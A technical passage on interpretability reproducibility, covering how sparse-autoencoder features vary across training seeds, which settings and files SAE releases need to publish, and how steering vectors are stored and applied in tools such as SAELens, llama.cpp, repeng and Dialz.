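One-to-one matching pairs every feature in A with a different feature in B and makes the total similarity as high as possible. Of the six possible matchings, the best is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Its mean similarity is

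(0.95 + 0.60 + 0.65) / 3 ≈ 0.73

If two features must have a similarity of at least 0.7 to count as the same, only A1 and B1 match, so the SAEs share one feature in three. Mean similarity and the share of matching features can therefore give very different impressions of how similar two SAEs are.

There are too many ways to match 131,000 features to try them all, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching efficiently. Paulo and Belrose also matched the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

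### How much changes with the seed

By this test, two SAEs with 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features, and two with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs for Pythia, and about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and for TopK SAEs with a higher k, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU and Gated ones. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

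Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would activate. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the legal feature.

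Using the same seed for every SAE can make features look more consistent across SAEs than they would with different seeds. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think those matches probably depended on the shared seed.

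### A case for measuring consistency

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should treat feature consistency as an essential test of an SAE and report it routinely. It proposes scoring consistency by the mean similarity between two runs' features after matching them one to one, ignoring signs. The score would be 0.73 in the three-feature example, and it was 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M.

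Common features were the most consistent. Those that activated on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Matched features with higher similarity also had explanations that agreed more closely. A language model rated this agreement at an average of 8.28 out of 10 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58, and 1.71 for pairs below 0.12.

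Song and colleagues compared seven designs and found that TopK and BatchTopK, a variant that sets the limit for a whole batch, scored highest for consistency. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK less stable than ReLU. The two studies measured stability differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, but their set-ups also differed. For each design, Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency score. Their ReLU SAEs also contained many rarely active features, which lowered the average score. So neither result shows that one design is more stable in general.

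Song and colleagues also show theoretically that any two SAEs must contain the same features, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct their data perfectly with exactly k active features and the data and decoder directions meet certain conditions. Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, so this guarantee does not apply to them directly.

A low score does not necessarily mean that either SAE is wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data built from 80 known directions. The SAEs matched the known directions closely (0.95) but agreed less well with each other (0.77), because different runs used the spare features differently.

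Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers shouldn't expect it to list every feature the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a useful division is more useful if it is stable. Researchers could then carry explanations over from one SAE to the next without interpreting every feature again.

### Are unstable features just noise?

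In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with a different seed. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

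Stable features carried most of the useful signal. The researchers removed some features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse its predictions became. Unstable features activate less often and more weakly, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened the predictions far more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns, and "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

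However, unstable features were not random. Their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, and the region that they occupied in one SAE closely matched the region in another. Three dimensions are enough to show how two SAEs can agree on a region but not on its features. Suppose one SAE uses three perpendicular directions, and another uses

- (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)
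- (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

with coordinates along the first SAE's directions. These three are also perpendicular and cover the same space. But no similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 the SAEs share no features at all.

Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with synthetic data, in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but the researchers say it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

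Few features were stable in SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of these SAEs' features could still score highly, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a feature would appear again with another seed.

### Training more stable SAEs

Longer training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the design had a larger effect:

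| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable across runs, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose, but it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK and reconstructed activations almost as well.

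Another method combines several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one.

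A cheaper method adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the last two terms are the sums of squared weights. They held every decoder direction at length 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Live features are those the SAE still uses after training.

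The gain is smaller in absolute terms because the penalty eliminated about 90% of the features. The SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering had 16,384 live features without the penalty and 1,699 with it. If the shares above apply to these SAEs, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

The steering results are also hard to compare, because the researchers steered only with features that had a valid explanation. All 300 features they sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but 115 of the 300 from the penalized SAE did not. A language model judged that steering had worked in 6.3% of samples with the ordinary SAE and 13.0% with the penalized SAE. Counting the 115 excluded features as failures would lower the second figure to 8.0%.

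Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes simply from having fewer features, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs overlap more. Their suspicion remains untested because they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 features. Their experiments also covered only one small language model and a set of handwritten digit images.

### Stable scores with different features

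An earlier study showed that an SAE's overall scores are little help in judging whether its features are stable. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three types of SAE on GPT-2 small. The standard type was trained to reconstruct activations. The end-to-end type had no reconstruction objective and was trained to preserve the model's predictions when its output replaced the original activations. The third type was trained to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers.

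With a second seed, all three types of SAE had nearly the same sparsity and effect on predictions as with the first. The standard and third types also learned similar features with both seeds, but the end-to-end type learned quite different ones. Braun and colleagues concluded that many sets of features can lead to the same predictions by different routes through the model. Readers could not have seen from the overall scores alone that the end-to-end SAEs' features varied more between seeds.

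In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report a similar contrast outside language models. They trained SAEs on networks that solve equations from physics, and only 1–2% of features had a similarity above 0.7 across SAE seeds. They also measured how concentrated the effect of removing a feature was, and say this was stable for four of the six equations. But they compared retrained networks with one SAE each, so the result doesn't show that two SAEs for the same network would agree.

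### What a fixed seed can establish

A recorded seed lets someone rerun the training and get the same SAE, or nearly the same one if the hardware differs. Published weights are more dependable, because everyone who loads them studies the same features. But neither shows whether training with a different seed would produce those features. If a paper describes feature 1466 of a published SAE, readers can confirm what activates it, but not whether it would appear in an SAE trained with another seed.

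To find out whether a feature recurs, researchers have to train more SAEs and look for the same direction in each. Two extra seeds are a start, but a feature that reappears in 70% of runs would still turn up in both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If no single feature in a new SAE matches the direction, a combination of several may still reproduce it, and the original finding may then hold for the region those features cover together.

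A difference of means doesn't depend on a random seed, because its calculation has no random starting point. A second run with the same model and statements gives the same vector, apart from rounding.

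## What must be published with a trained autoencoder?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a different seed can produce mostly different features, so readers need the original weights to check a claim about one feature. They also need to know which layer's activations to use and how to scale them, because an SAE returns a plausible list of features even when either is wrong.

### The files in a SAELens release

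The Hugging Face user BayesianMonster, in *sae_lens_final*, published an SAE as three files, with no description:

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `sae_weights.safetensors` | 151 MB | The encoder, the decoder and their offsets |
| `cfg.json` | 2.3 kB | The settings |
| `sparsity.safetensors` | 98.4 kB | How often each feature activates |

The sizes alone reveal the SAE's dimensions. At four bytes per number, the third file has room for 24,576 features. The encoder and decoder then fill 151 MB if the activations are 768 numbers wide:

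2 × 768 × 24,576 × 4 bytes ≈ 151 MB

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have activations of the same width, so an autoencoder's input size doesn't identify the model or layer it was trained on. A reader needs the 2.3 kB `cfg.json` file for that information.

To load an SAE, a researcher gives SAELens two names, `release` and `sae_id`. For an SAE trained with the library, `release` is the name of a Hugging Face repository and `sae_id` is the path to a folder inside it. For well-known collections, `release` can also be a short name that SAELens looks up in its own registry file. Neither name includes a revision, so if the owner replaces the weights, the same line of code will load the new ones.

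SAELens recommends using the hook point as the folder name, but some users put much more into it. One folder in seonglae's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library* has a name that starts with the model, the hook point and the number of features and ends in `topk_64_0.0003_49_fineweb_1024`. In that ending, `topk` is the type of SAE, 64 is its k, `fineweb` is the dataset and 1024 is the context size. The 0.0003 is probably the learning rate, and the 49 is probably the seed, because the repository also contains a version with 42.

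At the other extreme, a test upload by chanind, in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, has folders called `166670336`, `333336576` and `500002816`. These are probably checkpoints named by the number of training tokens, but only someone who knows the library would guess this. All three numbers are multiples of 4,096, a common batch size in SAELens, and they fall at about one third, two thirds and the end of a run of 500 million tokens.

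### Why safetensors replaced pickled files

Researchers used to share most PyTorch weights as files saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and some still do. A pickled file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call any function on the user's machine, so loading someone else's SAE can run arbitrary code. A safetensors file contains only a header listing each array's name, type and shape, followed by the numbers themselves, with no place for code. A program can also read one array from it without loading the rest.

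The SAE in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is a 4.3 GB pickle file. Hugging Face scans such files and lists their imports. It found three in this one, all of which PyTorch uses to rebuild ordinary arrays, and marked the file as safe. Recent versions of PyTorch also load only plain data by default.

Converting an SAE to another format does not supply missing settings. For its Llama 3.3 70B SAE, Goodfire gives the layer and the average number of active features in the text of the model card, where a program can't easily find them. Neuronpedia's page for exploring that SAE, *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf*, displays "No Configuration Found".

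### What goes wrong when a setting is missing

The model's name has to distinguish the base version from the chat version. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Goodfire provides one for the Instruct version. Both versions have activations 4,096 numbers wide, so either SAE will run on either model without an error. The name also needs a revision, which the metadata described in SAELens's usage guide doesn't include.

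The model an autoencoder was trained on can be ambiguous even when the release names it. The Hugging Face user dams2005 released *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a set of SAEs for a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. The description correctly identifies the model as Olmo-3-7B-Think, but the family tree on the same Hugging Face page lists the base model as Olmo-3-1025-7B, its pretrained ancestor. A program that takes the model name from the family tree would load the ancestor instead.

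An SAE attached at the wrong hook point receives activations it was not trained on. `blocks.20.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream before layer 20, so a user who takes the output of layer 20 is one layer too late. A name that matches no hook point in the model can be even more misleading, because the 2024 source code of SAELens then reports the problem, skips the SAE and runs the model as usual. A researcher who misses the message could conclude that the SAE reconstructs its activations perfectly. If the release doesn't name a hook point, a researcher can try the SAE at every layer and look for the lowest reconstruction error, although neighbouring layers may give similar results.

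Context size matters because an SAE trained on passages of 1,024 tokens has never received an activation from position 5,000, so its features may be less reliable there. A user who doesn't know the context size could mistake errors caused by a passage's length for effects of its content. To cover different lengths, dams2005 mixed passages of 512–2,048, 3,500–5,000 and 7,000–8,192 tokens.

Many models expect a special start-of-text token before the first word. Leaving it out changes the activations at later positions too, because attention can no longer read from it. Goodfire observes in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that the activations of such tokens often have a very large magnitude. One SAELens example leaves out the first position when it counts active features, and including it could give a different average for the same SAE.

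The settings have to record the SAE type, which determines what happens to the raw feature scores. If a loader treats a JumpReLU SAE as a ReLU one, it ignores the thresholds, and features with scores between zero and their thresholds are active when they should be off. The weight matrices have the same shapes in both types, so checking them would not reveal the mistake. The settings also have to record whether the encoder subtracts the offset b_dec, because SAELens makes this step optional.

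Users can run an SAE without its training data, but they can't tell why it has the features it has. Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots, and found features for the formatting and repeated phrases of chat data, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. A dataset's name may also not be enough to recreate the training text. *openwebtext-llama3*, a pre-tokenized dataset published by chanind, comes with metadata that lists the tokenizer, context size, start token and document separator. The metadata also shows that the text was shuffled but doesn't include the seed, so other researchers can download the result but can't rebuild the same order from the original text.

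### A missing scaling factor

Normalization is the easiest of these settings to check with numbers. Suppose a researcher trains a JumpReLU SAE on activations from Gemma 2 2B, which are 2,304 numbers wide and, in this invented case, have an average length of 192. SAELens's rule gives a scaling factor of

√2,304 / 192 = 48 / 192 = 0.25

so the SAE trains on activations a quarter of their original size. Let all the biases be zero, and let one feature have a threshold of 3.

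For some token, the unscaled activation would give this feature a raw score of 8. The scaled activation gives 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is below the threshold, so the feature stays off. If a second researcher loads the same weights but doesn't scale the activations, the score is 8 and the feature switches on.

On unscaled activations, the correct threshold would be 3 / 0.25 = 12, so every raw score between 3 and 12 wrongly activates the feature. Above 12, the feature should be on, but its activation is four times as large as in training. The overall size of the reconstruction doesn't reveal the error, because skipping the initial scaling by 0.25 and the usual division by 0.25 at the end cancels out. An unusually high number of active features is a better warning sign.

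The missing factor usually distorts the scores in ReLU and TopK SAEs too, because trained SAEs usually have biases, which do not grow with the activations. With zero biases, these two types would not have this failure, since multiplying every score by four doesn't change which scores are positive or which are largest.

The factor depends on other settings. If each passage has 128 tokens and the start token's activation has a length of 3,000, while the others average 192, including the start token raises the average to about 214 and lowers the factor to 0.22. The 2024 code estimates the factor from a sample of up to 1,000 batches by default, so different text gives a slightly different value. According to a copy of the SAELens changelog at Safety CLI, the developers later began saving the estimate with each checkpoint. Before that, anyone who resumed from a checkpoint had to estimate it again.

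Developers can avoid the problem by folding the factor into the weights. They multiply W_enc by 0.25, divide W_dec and b_dec by 0.25, and leave b_enc and the thresholds unchanged. The SAE then accepts unscaled activations. Developers must also turn off scaling in the settings, or a loader will apply the factor twice. For example, a raw score of 16 should become 4 and switch the feature on, but scaling it twice reduces it to 1 and the feature stays off.

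Two of the seven SAEs from dams2005 apply layer normalization and reverse it after decoding. For direct analysis of the residual stream, dams2005 recommends the versions without layer normalization.

### Converting one type into another

SAELens deliberately changes the type of some SAEs when it saves them. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, with an average of k per token. Suppose that k is 2, the batch has two tokens, and each token has three scores:

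| | Scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 9, 7, 4 | 9, 7, 4 |
| Token B | 5, 2, 1 | 5 |

The SAE keeps the four highest scores in the batch, three of which belong to A. If A instead shares its batch with a token that scores 12, 10 and 8, the four highest are 12, 10, 9 and 8, so A keeps only the feature that scored 9, even though its own scores are the same.

BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch. This is acceptable in training, but afterwards it would make a sentence's active features depend on the other text in the batch. SAELens therefore saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, which keep every score above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 3, for example, a token keeps its scores of 9, 7 and 4 whatever else is in the batch. The average number of active features is then no longer exactly k, and it may be further from k on text unlike the training data.

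The conversion also means that the JumpReLU label in an SAE's settings describes how to run it, but not necessarily how it was trained. A release should record the original type as well, so that people can compare designs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of features recurring across seeds varied considerably with the design.

### Loading files from other libraries

Other conversions only change names and layouts. *ProbeSAE*, a set of SAE checkpoints, uses two formats. Its Gemma files store the settings under `sae_cfg` and the encoder under `sae.W_enc`, while its Llama files use `cfg` and `W_enc`. *ProbeSAE* provides a loader that handles both. Users can write such loaders for any library in SAELens, and they are encouraged to contribute good ones.

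A loader can introduce mistakes that were not in the original files. The SAELens changelog includes corrections to a typo in the registry and to the width of the larger Llama Scope SAEs. Some layout differences are easy for a program to detect. SAELens stores the encoder with one column per feature, the transpose of W_enc in the usual formula, and a loader that doesn't swap rows and columns will normally fail with a shape mismatch error.

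Code for loading an autoencoder can also go out of date. Since version 6 of SAELens, `SAE.from_pretrained` has returned only the SAE, whereas it used to return the settings and sparsity data too. Old scripts still work but produce a warning. Researchers who want the settings need another function, and the documentation gives two names for it. The name in the migration guide has an extra `load_` at the start.

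### How to test a conversion

The simplest test is to compare the converted weights with the originals. dams2005 did this and reports a maximum difference of 0.0, so the export didn't change any of the weights. The SAEs also loaded through SAELens, ran on both a CPU and a GPU, and produced finite reconstructions of 256 real activations from layer 31.

These tests would catch a damaged file but not a wrong input, because an SAE with intact weights produces finite reconstructions from the wrong input too. The instructions for layer 31 may contain this mistake. dams2005 trained on the layer's direct output but tells users to read `hidden_states[32]`, describing the two as equivalent. They are equivalent for the earlier layers, but layer 31 is the last of Olmo-3-7B-Think's 32 layers, and in Gemma and Llama models the last entry in `hidden_states` is already normalized. If the same is true of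 OLMo 3, users who follow the instructions will give the layer 31 SAE normalized activations, although it was trained on raw ones. Reading the layer's output directly avoids this risk.

A user could check the reconstruction error to test whether they have the right hook point, scaling and SAE type all at once. For this SAE, dams2005 reports a final normalized error of 0.327 in training. The user could reconstruct a few thousand fresh activations, calculate the error in the same way and see whether it is close to 0.33.

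Test inputs published with a trained autoencoder need to be real activations. The SAELens documentation demonstrates encoding with random numbers, but vectors of 2,304 standard normal values have an average length of about 48. SAELens's normalization gives activations the same average length, so a test with random vectors would not reveal a missing scaling factor.

If a conversion only changes an SAE's format, the original and converted SAEs should give the same feature activations on the same inputs, apart from rounding. Converting a BatchTopK SAE also changes what it computes, so the activations won't all match. The two versions should instead be compared on their average number of active features and their reconstruction error, both measured on text that was not used to set the threshold.

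### What the major releases include

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) set the pattern for large releases. The team trained JumpReLU SAEs on all layers and sublayers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on some layers of the 27B model. According to Google DeepMind (2024), this took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Few other groups could repeat this work, which is the main argument for publishing the weights.

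*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers all ten Gemma 3 models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes. It also includes models that span several layers and transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage, nearly five times as much as for the original.

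Goodfire published far fewer SAEs. Its January 2025 announcement covers one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 91 active features per token, and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with an average of 121.

| Release | SAEs | Widths and sparsities | Training code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | All layers of two models, some of a third | Several of each | Model card names no training data |
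| Gemma Scope 2 | All layers of ten models | 16,000 to about 1 million features; two or more sparsities | Tutorial on training; model card names no training data |
| Llama Scope | 256, covering every layer of one model | About 32,000 and 128,000 features | Training code |
| Goodfire | One layer in each of two models | One of each per model | Names the dataset; announcement offers no training code |
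| OLMo 3 | Seven, at four layers of one model | About 131,000 and 164,000 features; k of 64 or 128 | Code, training logs and a list of data sources |

All five releases include weights but not the full set of training activations. Any of them can be enough to rerun an analysis of one feature, but retraining the SAE with a new seed requires code and data. The small OLMo 3 release from dams2005 gives the most detail for this. Its description lists all 103 files from one text collection and 15 from another, the precision of the model and of the saved activations, and the number of activations used (about 20 million per layer), but it gives no revisions or seed.

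A well-documented SAE can still be a poor one. Twenty million activations is very few for 164,000 features. SAELens's tutorial uses six times as many for an SAE a tenth as wide. If dams2005 normalized the error by the variance, the layer 31 SAE leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. dams2005 says that nobody has labelled or checked the features.

Publishing SAEs at several sparsities lets others test whether a finding depends on one setting, but it also makes it easier to use the wrong SAE. Google's *Gemma Scope* model card for the 2B model warns of small labelling errors and says that some SAEs appear twice. It recommends the "canonical" SAEs, those whose average number of active features is closest to 100, and defines them by a particular commit of SAELens's registry file. The SAE that the card links for the Neuronpedia demo has an average of 71, which is part of its folder name.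 A paper that cites the folder `layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71` and the repository's revision identifies the SAE exactly, whereas a reader who is told only that the SAE is "canonical" has to find the right version of the registry.

For Gemma Scope 2, Google replaced these averages with labels such as small and medium. The ranges given for the labels differ between sources. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card gives 60–150 active features for "large", while Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives 90–150 for "big". The exact number is in a `config.json` file next to each SAE.

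That model card, for the 4B chat model, also contains loading code that probably fails. The code uses `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post` as the release, while SAELens's documentation uses `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. It then specifies layer 12 of 34, at about 35% of the model's depth, but the folder the card describes contains SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%. The card attributes the folder's SAEs to the 270M base model, so the text may come from a partly updated template. Users will notice if the code fails to load, but they could easily copy the wrong model name into a paper.

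### Goodfire's removed features

A release can also leave out part of the SAE itself. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Some were dead. The rest, which Goodfire judged harmful, mostly related to graphic descriptions of criminal content that the SAEs had picked up from the chat data.

Removing a live feature changes the reconstruction wherever that feature would have activated, while removing a dead one has no effect. Goodfire gives only the combined percentages, so readers can't tell whether the 30% is almost entirely dead features or includes thousands of live ones.

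Goodfire described the removals when it offered the SAEs through its own interface, which it has since closed. A few weeks later it released downloadable SAEs and said that these power the interface, but the announcement doesn't mention moderation. The size of the 70B file offers a clue. Llama 3.3 70B has activations 8,192 numbers wide. An SAE with eight times as many features, or 65,536, would need

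2 × 8,192 × 65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.29 GB

which agrees with the listed 4.3 GB. Deleting 3.5% of the features would have reduced the file to about 4.14 GB. If the SAE had 65,536 features to begin with, Goodfire either left the unwanted ones in the file or overwrote them, perhaps with zeros. Anyone who downloads the file can look for decoder directions that contain only zeros.

Whether features were overwritten or deleted matters for reruns. Overwriting keeps the numbering, so feature 1466 is the same feature in the full and moderated SAEs. Deleting a feature would shift the number of every feature after it. In either case, an experiment on the full SAE may not work on the moderated one, and the average reconstruction quality would overstate how well the moderated SAE reconstructs text about crime. A researcher who searches the moderated SAE for features about violence and finds none can't conclude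 that the model has no such features.

Withholding features affects safety research more than most other work, because safety researchers often study harmful content. Goodfire acknowledged the problem and invited them to request the unmoderated SAEs by email, but this means only people Goodfire approves can rerun results from those SAEs. Goodfire also wrote that it did not think releasing SAEs for current open models would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion. That weakens the case for withholding features, but the objection to distributing ready-made controls for graphic content remains. A list of the removed feature numbers, each marked as dead or harmful, would show researchers what is missing without giving them the features. The list for the 70B SAE would have about 2,300 entries.

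## What must be published with a steering vector?

A steering vector is much smaller than an SAE. One for Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up about 16 kB at four bytes per number. An SAE's reconstructions usually get worse when it receives the wrong activations, which helps users notice mistakes, but a steering vector has no similar check. A program can add it at any layer of any model whose activations have the same width, and the model will still produce text.

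### How length and strength combine

Suppose a steering vector v has a length of 10 and the strength a is 4. Adding a·v to an activation x then moves x by 4 × 10 = 40. Some tools first normalize the vector by dividing it by its own length, so the same strength moves x by only 4 × 1 = 4. If x has a length of 100, the raw vector moves x by 40% of x's length and the normalized one by 4%. If v is also perpendicular to x, the raw vector turns x by about 22 degrees and the normalized one by about 2.

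A release has to give the vector's length and state whether the steering strength applies before or after normalization. *constraint-carrier*, a small collection of vectors for three Qwen3 models, stores every vector at length 1, with a separate list of norms that appear to be the original lengths.

A steering strength expressed as a percentage of activation length is easier to apply to another layer or model than a raw strength, because activations vary in length. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) found that the average activation length at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was roughly the layer number. With a normalized vector, a strength of 8.5 is therefore about 57% of the average activation length at layer 15 but about 28% at layer 30.

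Steering strength also adds up when researchers steer at several layers. In their reproduction of the truth direction, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the same vector at every layer from 8 to 14. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so after layer 14 the total push is seven times what adding the vector at one layer would give, not counting how the model's own layers respond.

### Adding, clamping and capping

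The formula x + a·v adds the same amount whatever the model is doing. When v is the decoder direction of an SAE feature, researchers can instead clamp the feature, which means setting its activation to a fixed value c. If the feature's current activation is f, clamping replaces x with

x + (c − f)·v

The highest recorded activation of the feature Louapre steered was 4.77. With a normalized vector, adding at strength 8.5 always moves x by 8.5, while clamping the feature at 8.5 moves x by 8.5 where the feature is off but by only 3.73 where it is already at 4.77.

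Capping changes an activation only when it leaves an allowed range. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced a demo of capping for the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona. Visitors can compare the normal and capped versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For a normalized v and a lower limit t, capping leaves x alone if x·v is at least t, and otherwise replaces it with

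x + (t − x·v)·v

Capping with a limit of 20 leaves an activation that scores 25 along the steering vector v unchanged and raises one that scores 12 to 20. The release of a capping vector must therefore include a limit for each layer, instead of the strength that other releases need.

### What a complete record contains

The record below describes Louapre's first experiment with the Eiffel Tower feature. The file name is invented, and angle brackets mark values that researchers would fill in for a release.

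```
model: {name: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, revision: <commit>}
vector: {file: eiffel.safetensors, sha256: <hash>, length: 1.0}
source: {sae: <name and revision>, layer: 15, feature: 21576}
apply:
  hook_point: output of layer 15, counting from 0
  positions: every token of the prompt and the reply
  operation: add
  strength: 8.5
  positive_strength: more about the Eiffel Tower
  typical_activation_length: 15
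chat_template: <template and revision>
system_prompt: You are a helpful assistant.
generation: {temperature: 1.0, max_tokens: 256}
```

For a vector computed from contrasting prompts, the `source` field should contain the prompts, the token position and the method. Changing the position can produce an almost entirely different vector, even when the model, layer and label stay the same. *constraint-carrier* computes its vectors as differences of means between prompts that include a constraint and prompts that omit it. In a pilot, it took activations either from the last token or by max-pooling, which normally means keeping the highest value in each dimension across all the tokens. The median angle between the resulting directions was about 88 degrees (a cosine of 0.03), roughly what two unrelated directions would give.

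The sign needs recording because the method doesn't always determine it. A difference of means points towards the group the researcher subtracted from. Principal component analysis (PCA), another common method, finds the line along which the data vary most, but v and −v describe that line equally well, so someone has to choose between them. A user who steers for honesty with the wrong sign will make the model less honest.

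Chat templates are easy to get wrong, even in official instructions. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, includes a tool for computing steering vectors. Every command in the tool's guide, *cvector-generator*, loads a Llama 3 model, but the sample prompts for computing a vector use a different template's markers. The sample prompt for testing the vector ends the user's message with closing markers from both templates. The model will still reply, but its activations may differ from those in a correctly formatted conversation.

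### Which settings do the file formats store?

llama.cpp calls steering vectors control vectors and reads them from GGUF files, the format it also uses for model weights. The code that added this feature, llama.cpp's *llama : add support for control vectors*, looks for one vector per layer, with names such as `direction.1` and `direction.2`. It checks that each contains 32-bit numbers and has the same width as the model's activations. It does not check which model the vectors came from. Users type the strength and the range of layers on the command line, and if they leave out the range, llama.cpp uses every layer except layer 0.

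The default layer range in llama.cpp can change an experiment. *repeng* (Vogel, 2024) is a Python library that computes control vectors and exports them to GGUF. In its main example, the user chooses 13 layers of Mistral-7B when preparing the model for steering, so the choice isn't part of the vector. If the exported file has directions for all the layers, a llama.cpp user who gives no range will steer at 31 layers instead of 13.

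Dialz, a similar library, stores a model type with its vectors. The example in its documentation (Cardiff NLP, *vectors*) is "mistral", which identifies a family of models but not a particular one. Users set the strength when they apply the vector, and can also rescale the steered activation to its original length or replace addition with another operation.

| Format | Stored with the vectors | Set by the user |
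|---|---|---|
| *repeng* | A direction for each layer | Layers, strength |
| GGUF in llama.cpp | A direction for each layer | Layer range, strength |
| Dialz (Cardiff NLP) | Model type, a direction for each layer | Layers, strength, rescaling, operation |
| *constraint-carrier* | Normalized directions, norms, source model, extraction settings | Strength, where and how to apply the vector |

The vLLM-Lens extension for Inspect records how to apply a vector but not where it came from, while *constraint-carrier* has the opposite gap. A complete format would need to record both.

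GGUF is the closest of these to a common standard, because *repeng* and Dialz can both export to it. But according to Dialz's documentation, llama.cpp does not yet support the GGUF files Dialz exports, although llama.cpp has read control vectors from GGUF since 2024. The documentation may be out of date, or Dialz's files may differ in some detail, so users should test a file before relying on it.

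Programs can also apply the same vector differently. llmixer's *ExllamaV2-Control-Vectors* provides code for using control vectors in ExLlamaV2, another program for running models. This code rescales each activation to its original length after adding the vector, whereas llama.cpp's original code only adds the vector. If an activation has a length of 100 and the vector pushes it by 40 at a right angle, its length grows to about 108, and rescaling it to 100 reduces the push to about 37. A push of 400 would shrink to about 97, so the two programs differ most at high strengths.

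For some models, llama.cpp didn't apply the vector at all. Its code has a separate function for each model architecture, and its developers later fixed the one for Command R models, which had left out the step that adds the control vector. They found the same omission for Qwen2 and other models. More recently, release b8416 added the step for Qwen3.5, Qwen-Next and the remaining models that lacked it. In the original code, the vector would still have loaded for these models, so users would have received ordinary replies and no error message.

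### What individuals publish

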